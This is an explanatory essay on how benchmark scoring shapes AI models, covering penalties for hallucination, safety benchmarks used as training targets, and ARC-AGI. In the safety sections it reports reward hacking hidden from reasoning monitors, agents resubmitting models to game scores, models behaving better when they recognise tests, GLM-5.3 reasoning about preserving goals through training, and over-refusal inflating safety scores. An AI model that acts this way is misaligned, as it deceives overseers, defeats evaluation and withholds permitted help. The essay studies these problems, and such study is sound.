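In the 2025 figures, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. If one point were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51.

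The rerun suggests that o4-mini's lead had little to do with knowledge, since GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate once both models guessed freely. The ordinary accuracy score measured willingness to guess as well as knowledge, which inflated o4-mini's score. GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer another 61.7 per cent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right.

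### Why they want the old tests rescored

Researchers had already built tests specifically for hallucination. OpenAI argues that these have little effect beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with a simpler bad habit, starting too many answers with "Certainly". A developer could fix that with one extra test, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But saying "I don't know" lowers a model's score on every test that counts only correct answers, so a developer who improves the model's result on a new hallucination test may have to report worse results on most of the others. Kalai and colleagues would therefore keep the influential benchmarks' questions and change the marking, whereas renewal replaces the questions.

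The 2026 paper tests how such a change would affect a developer's choices. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok 4. A team that chose its methods by accuracy would reject the check. When each question came with a stated one-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score, in GPT-5's case from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

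The penalty accounts for most of this result, since the check also improved all four scores when Kalai and colleagues applied a one-point penalty without telling the models. Announcing the rule matters more when errors carry no penalty, because a cautious model has to be told that it may guess. The check also improved scores under that rule, but in a different form: the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one unchanged technique works best under every rule.

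### Penalties enter the rankings

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalises wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering a question raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above the threshold of 0.5.

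AA-Omniscience was a new test, the remedy that Kalai and colleagues had considered inadequate. But Artificial Analysis then added it to its Intelligence Index, a composite score on which many AI companies want to rank first. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the index replaced three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, with a group that included AA-Omniscience. MMLU-Pro was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in version 5.0.1.

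A developer can therefore now climb a prominent ranking by making a model guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise partly to fewer hallucinations. The model scored 53 on the index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that another Google model had taken first place and led four component tests, including AA-Omniscience.

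One revision comes closer to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because it changes how an existing test is marked. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives AI agents legal work and grades the documents they produce. In version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' edition, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. The score still can't fall below zero, so an agent that would fail anyway loses no points by inventing a precedent.

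Developers differ in whether the scores they report penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety and performance report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Google featured plain accuracy on SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3. But OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that a model should ideally give as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible, and the test records "not attempted" as a separate result. Changing a test's scoring has limited effect if companies can still advertise accuracy alone.

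### Do models now abstain more?

For its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. It calls this the hallucination rate. When the test launched, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported rates of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 81 for GPT-5.1 and 64 for Grok 4. By April 2026 the lowest rate was 17 per cent, for a version of Grok 4.20. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the edition launched in October, puts Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11.

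The figures are not strictly comparable because the new edition dropped questions that had become too easy. But removing questions that nearly every model gets right hardly affects a rate that counts only failures. Google's newer models do behave differently on this kind of question. This doesn't show that Google trained them towards this score, since the company could have had other reasons to reduce errors, such as customer complaints.

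Other developers' models have changed less. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days after its researchers' paper appeared in *Nature*. Artificial Analysis measured the model's accuracy at 57 per cent, the highest of any it had tested, but the website Live in the Future reports that the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90 per cent.

Claude Fable 5.1 shows a milder form of the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' later results it has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but a net score of only 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly and given a partial answer or none to the other 10 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59 per cent right and fewer than 5 per cent wrong. Claude's higher accuracy may reflect greater knowledge or more guessing.

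A low hallucination rate is not much of an achievement by itself. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of what it couldn't answer. The net score partly guards against this, because a model that never answers gets zero.

### Who picks the penalty?

The choice of *t* can decide which model wins. On the figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon when the penalty for an error is below about half a point, a threshold of roughly 0.35. With a larger penalty, Gemini wins. This assumes that neither model would answer differently if it knew the penalty. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how annoying a refusal is, and the results don't measure either.

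Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They propose stating it openly and testing each model at several values to see whether it adjusts. That is fairer to the models, but it leaves open how cautious they should be when nobody has stated a threshold, as in nearly all ordinary use. The 2026 paper concedes that conventional tests have an advantage here. Someone asking about a drug dose might want different behaviour from someone filling in a crossword. So far test-makers and developers have chosen the penalties, but a renegotiation would have to include people like these.

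High penalties also favor not answering. In the 2026 experiment, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check when the announced penalties were 3 and 9 points. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of overconfidence, since the models were told the rule and answered anyway. But a developer who used such a score to choose between versions of a model might keep ones that refuse questions they could have answered.

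Some evidence of over-caution comes from a small test of older models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when they lacked evidence. On 50 items, this eliminated hallucinations but produced 10 per cent over-cautious abstentions on items the models could have answered. Better-designed training may avoid much of this over-caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

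### How much of the habit comes from scoring?

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, before anyone has scored the model on a benchmark. The model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the collection is true.

The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. A statement counts as "judged true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The proof shows that

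error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* the number of false ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so *V*/*E* is tiny. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will get about half the quiz wrong, and by the formula, nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

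Most models know some birthdays. Famous people's birthdays appear in many places, while an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. A related result is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues use right-or-wrong scoring to explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, when developers could teach a model to admit ignorance. Such scoring can't explain where hallucinations come from. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its post, conceding that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

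Scoring may not be the only reason they survive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also blames right-or-wrong tests, but adds that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, much as users' approval can teach a model to flatter. It also points out that models lack a good way to estimate what they don't know. Both problems would remain even if every benchmark penalised errors.

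There is little direct evidence that benchmark scores caused the habit. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, described the original work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but not how any company chose its methods. OpenAI's models also haven't consistently behaved as scoring rules would encourage. GPT-5-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA at a time when abstaining lowered its accuracy score, and GPT-5.5 later guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, although a well-known test by then penalised guessing.

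In the usual method of training models on short factual questions, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong or uncertain one earns 0, as in most benchmarks. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that also gives 1 for openly admitting uncertainty. Before this training, the model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent of its earlier level. It is perhaps surprising that Qwen3-8B still attempted almost half the questions, since a model could get full marks under the new reward by never answering.

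This is good evidence that changing the reward can reduce guessing. It is weaker evidence that rewards created the habit, because the model already guessed when the experiment began. It is weaker still as evidence about benchmarks, because developers also use them to choose between finished versions. A more direct test would start with several versions of one model and run two lines of development. At each step, the first line would keep the most accurate version and the second would keep the version with the best penalised score. If the first line ended up guessing more on questions from outside the tests, the scoring rule would be the likely cause.

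## Safety tests as targets of training

Developers try to train several faults out of their models, including making up answers, deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistakes and helping with dangerous requests. A safety benchmark measures how often a model does such things. Developers who train against a fault want the score to change, so it may seem odd to criticize them for training to the test.

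A model that can behave well may pass a test of conduct just by doing so whenever it suspects a test, much as a driver keeps to the speed limit beside an examiner. Tests of ability mostly lack this weakness, because a model that knows it is taking a coding test still has to write working code.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, but in only 1 per cent of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5.5 per cent. If a later version recognises 90 per cent of them, the rate falls to 1.9 per cent, although the model behaves no better in ordinary use. Testers also often have to rely on signs of misconduct, and a model can improve its score by showing fewer of them.

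### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of trouble because it often shows when a model is about to use a reward hack, which is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

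Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not lead to a production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

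That last figure is a share of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The wording fell much more steeply, by 61 per cent, perhaps because the model wrote less about each shortcut or stopped discussing ones it decided against. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

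In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the wording, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since a model can also discover more shortcuts by practising for a reward.

The penalty made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy resembles the Olmo team's decision not to use some benchmarks when making development choices, because both preserve a source of evidence that developers have not optimised for.

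Even unpenalised reasoning is incomplete, since the model left one shortcut in nine unmentioned at the start of the run. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

### Ten faults and the tests kept secret

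*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to train towards safety tests and then check the result elsewhere. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. They worked on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model acts against what people intend, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on an open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. For up to two days, they repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores.

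The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the model had made:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, which were either whole benchmarks or separate parts of one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, so a method had to improve scores on every test to do well. If a method closes 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 4 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 34 per cent, but the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16 per cent.

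The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that Chen and colleagues had held back one more benchmark for each failure. On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on this secret benchmark. Some of the secret benchmarks were harder checks than others. The one for hallucination was a different dataset, while the one for power seeking was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

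Chen and colleagues then used the secret benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so those benchmarks also became selection targets. Petri was the cleaner check because nobody had selected methods by their Petri results. In this audit, one AI model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

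This is stronger evidence of real improvement than most developers offer for their scores, because the gains appeared in conversations that shared no format or scenarios with the benchmarks. But the researcher, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, so a shared blind spot could have gone undetected.

Anthropic reports that the agents also did better than human researchers, closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception compared with the researchers' 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Luck also inflated the agents' figure, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The same can happen when a company tests many variants on Chatbot Arena. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try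 to get a higher score by chance.

### Where the gains stopped carrying over

The results were very different when the agents had only one benchmark to aim at. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in a document or web page. Its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the target benchmark, but only 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark and −11.9 per cent on a third, where the model became worse. Three larger teams each aimed at one test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Each team raised its score on its own test, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on the other tests.

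In the main experiment, which used several benchmarks, gains carried over much better, though perhaps not all the way to the top of the agents' own ranking of methods. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in that ranking. A lower Petri score indicates safer behavior.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
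| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking made the model much safer, but moving from the middle to the top made no measurable difference. If that pattern is real, the gain from the middle to the top was score inflation. Four methods per failure are too few to be sure, and Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

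The easiest way for the agents to improve a safety score was to make the model refuse more. Chen and colleagues had expected this and rejected any method that made a model turn down too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, one of the refusal tests, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for the accepted ones. One rejected method produced a model that answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

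Larger models had the same problem. In a week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B, the agents tried to improve ten kinds of conduct at once. Their best acceptable version scored 21.61 on the combined measure, and their best rejected version scored 48.02. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too much. An evaluator who left out the check on refusals would have rated the rejected version more than twice as good. What counted as a safer model therefore depended on a check that Chen and colleagues chose before the agents started.

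### Safety or general ability?

An older doubt was that many safety benchmarks actually measured general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score and compared it with their safety scores. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer without doing any safety work.

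Chen and colleagues' experiment separates safety from ability more directly than Ren and colleagues' comparison of different models, because it compares each model with a briefly retrained copy of itself. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and scores on school mathematics did so in seven. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell in all ten. An increase in general ability is therefore unlikely to explain the safety gains.

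The drops in IFEval scores raise the opposite worry, that the training made the models less useful. For five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues checked for lost ability, but with only 200 questions they could not reliably detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. They say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

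Some newer measures are less prone to this confusion. For example, a very small model has had the best result on Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate.

### Models that notice the test

In the cases so far, developers changed the model in response to a benchmark. A model that recognises a test can respond to it directly, as a teacher or a hospital manager does.

Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but the number of remarks is a poor measure of how often they suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording, and found no large change in how the model reasoned about being tested. Given Google's experience, a fall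 in such remarks would be just as hard to interpret.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI describes how a model can work out that it is in a safety test, wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, and then comply with a dangerous one. The test then makes the model look worse than it may be in ordinary use. OpenAI adds that, late in one kind of reward-based training, the model's reasoning about tests and graders became so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model believed it was being tested.

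At least one model, GLM-5.3, also sometimes reasons about what training will do to it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The model occasionally reasoned that if it did something wrong, training might reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely later. Nobody had asked it to consider this, and the tests didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during the model's training.

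In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and keep those goals. Its safety scores would then improve without the change in goals that they are meant to measure.

The transcripts show that such reasoning occurs, but give little idea of how common it is or how often it changes what a model does. Some evidence also suggests that training by reward doesn't always make a model favour its grader's preferences. To measure this, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave versions of a model from different stages of training invented documents about what the grader and some other authority, such as users or the law, preferred, then tracked whose preferences the model followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo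 3 and did not reproduce their reward-seeking result. This was one person's course project on one model, but it is a reason not to generalise from the models in which researchers have seen this behaviour.

Measuring the pressures in training may give a better account of causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a given trait more common. If the framework works on large commercial models, developers could check whether a safety reward is producing good conduct or only conduct that the grader scores highly.

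### When aiming at the test is the point

A defender of safety training can reply that a safety criterion is meant to change the model. Developers measure deception in order to reduce it, and if training a model towards the measure makes it deceive people less, the constitutive effect is a benefit.

This reply is convincing when the test measures the fault directly. If a user insists that a wrong answer is right and the model gives in, the fault is visible in the model's answer. A model that has learned to stand firm across many different subjects and conversations has improved, whatever its developers were aiming at. The reply fails when the test measures only a sign of the fault, as with the wording in Google's training run, because training can remove the sign without removing the fault.

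Even for a visible fault, the developer needs results from tests that nobody used for training or selection, and a measure of what the improvement made worse. Chen and colleagues had both. Their results support the defender for these ten failures, at least in small models, which probably recognise tests less often than large ones do. The researchers did not check whether the improvements last through long training by reward on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo.

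In a further experiment closer to commercial conditions, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on alignment, against 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But this time the agent was trying to score well on Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The researchers also sensibly rejected any version that showed more awareness of being tested, but a judge can only detect awareness that shows in the conversation. Rejecting such versions may therefore favour models that notice tests without saying so, for the same reason that Google's penalty favoured unmentioned shortcuts. The pressure is much weaker here, though, because the agent was choosing among a few dozen versions, not rewarding every attempt.

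Developers may be able to use a monitor without making it a training target. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the cheating a monitor finds can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead directs whatever the model learns from the detected attempts into a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have so far tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

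All these methods depend on somebody having already decided what good conduct is and how to score it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments towards a given aim from working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues' agents did the first kind of work, after people had chosen the ten failures, approved the benchmarks and decided how many refusals were too many.

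The second kind of work is harder to judge, because no benchmark can show whether the aim was right. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could produce a persuasive but badly mistaken case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Errors would go unnoticed on tasks that people can't judge reliably. The danger would be greatest if developers had come to define safety as good scores, because they would then have no reason to look for such errors.

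Some evidence suggests that this redefinition has not gone far. In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic was responding to what models had done in those incidents, not to a worse result on a safety benchmark.

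## ARC-AGI: a test its makers redesign when it is solved

Most of the tests described so far changed only after somebody found a fault in them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a small non-profit, plans the revisions to its test, ARC-AGI, in advance. It publishes puzzles that people can solve and the best AI models cannot, and once models catch up, it publishes harder or different ones. The test is now in its third version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

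### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first version in 2019 to accompany his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He thought it was a mistake to judge intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. A chess program may beat every human and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula for one task is

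intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

Each puzzle in the first version consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one grid without a partner. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. In one public puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines, some closed and some with gaps. In the second grids, the space inside every closed outline is yellow. The puzzles require no language or facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays in one piece or that a shape can enclose a space.

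The score is the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't measure the denominator of Chollet's formula, because nobody can tell from an answer how much practice the solver has had. Chollet tried to control for practice by making every puzzle different and keeping the official ones secret.

### Five years on the first version

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by program search. A programmer writes a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and the computer tries combinations until one turns every example input into its output. With 100 operations, there are 100 million ways to apply four in a row and ten billion ways to apply five, so the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

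Bigger language models did not raise scores on the test much. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score reached only about 34 per cent.

In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up ARC Prize and offered more than $1 million. The best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during that year's contest, largely through test-time training. A language model normally stops learning before anyone uses it. In test-time training, a program takes the few examples in each new puzzle, makes variations by rotating them or swapping their colours, and briefly trains the model on these before it produces an answer. This is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence, since the model learns something from a handful of examples.

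The contest report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), also notes that basic program search could have reached 49 per cent as early as 2020. Almost half the hidden puzzles therefore needed little more than time and computing power, which was a fault in the test by its makers' own standard.

### OpenAI's o3 and the practice puzzles

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize had worked with OpenAI to test it on hidden puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. The model scored 75.7 per cent within the spending limit and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model released earlier that year, had scored about 5 per cent. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, appeared in OpenAI's announcement video.

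OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on three quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that people solve these puzzles without working through hundreds of others first. Without a score for a version of o3 that had not seen those puzzles, nobody could say how much the training had helped.

OpenAI had broken no rule in training o3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the public puzzles as a way to expose test-takers to all the core knowledge they need, and the hidden puzzles were different. But Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes from experience, so training that the rules allowed could still make o3 look more intelligent than it was.

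In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI said it had not trained this version on ARC puzzles, and it scored 53 per cent at its medium setting. It was also a smaller model, so the lack of ARC training may not explain the whole drop from the earlier version's 75.7 per cent. If OpenAI's statement is right, about two thirds of the jump from GPT-4o's score to 75.7 per cent did not require deliberate training on the public puzzles.

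### Harder puzzles, and models that knew the format

By then the second version was out, having launched in March 2025. Its puzzles look the same but require several steps of reasoning, often with rules that interact. The average person spends about 300 seconds on one, compared with 30 on one from the first version. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored zero and reasoning systems scored only in single digits, while every puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

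The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the winners, from the chip company NVIDIA, reached 24 per cent. They generated many artificial puzzles to train a fairly small model, then used test-time training. Many leading entries also worked by refinement. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the test, describes this as a loop in which a program proposes solutions, checks them against some signal and tries again. One prize-winning example, SOAR, used a language model to write candidate programs and then trained the model on its own search attempts. ARC Prize says SOAR solved up to 52 per cent of the first version's puzzles.

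A year later, the second version had been solved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent, the threshold for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. The systems were open and ran offline on puzzles their developers had not seen.

The foundation now doubts what such scores mean for the big commercial models. Anyone can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation says it believes something like this has happened, by accident or design. Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or its colours, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and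 "Magenta (6)", which match the ARC colour code.

That shows the model had seen ARC puzzles, which have been on the web since 2019, but not how many points this added to its score. Disguising the puzzles' colours and layout, in a check like the one Chen and Yang's group used on SWE-bench, would give a better idea.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a click on a cell. The games have no instructions or stated goal. The foundation thought the older puzzles did not test exploration or choosing a goal, because the solver was given all the information and told what to produce.

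This version also measures efficiency directly, at least in part. For each level a model completes, its score is

(actions people needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. Later levels carry more weight. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent. One that finishes only the easy first level of each five-level game, in 3.7 times as many actions, gets about 0.5 per cent.

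The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, while the foundation put humans at 100. A model with 0.5 per cent may still have been solving opening levels, though clumsily. The human figure is a group result. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person would not necessarily finish them all.

To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and made the hidden ones different in kind from the public ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and the other half are for the contest.

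Scores stayed very low for a few months. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1 per cent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and by the end of that month, according to Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent.

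### Should a model remember its last move?

OpenAI disputed the 7.8 per cent score. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed the low score to the harness, the software that relays the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to Noqta's summary, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving a record that the model had moved a block but not why. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed about 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model condense older material. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

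The foundation had reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. One, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at zero on another. Chollet would not allow harnesses made to beat the benchmark, but he would allow general settings that any customer can switch on.

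By September the foundation was reporting two kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The December figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
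| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2 | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still enormous for two months. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best standard result. Scores on this test evidently depend heavily on what a model can retain between moves.

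Both columns are defensible. The standard harness treats every company's model alike. The adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the foundation also wants models and people to face the same test, and a person playing a game remembers why they made the last move. Measured with the adapter, models had caught up with people within six months of the launch. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

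Scores are lower in the contest for open systems. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent, and no one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for this version.

### Did the methods work anywhere else?

ARC-AGI may have helped to make better systems if the methods that beat it also work on other tasks; otherwise, the effort would have produced a lot of score inflation.

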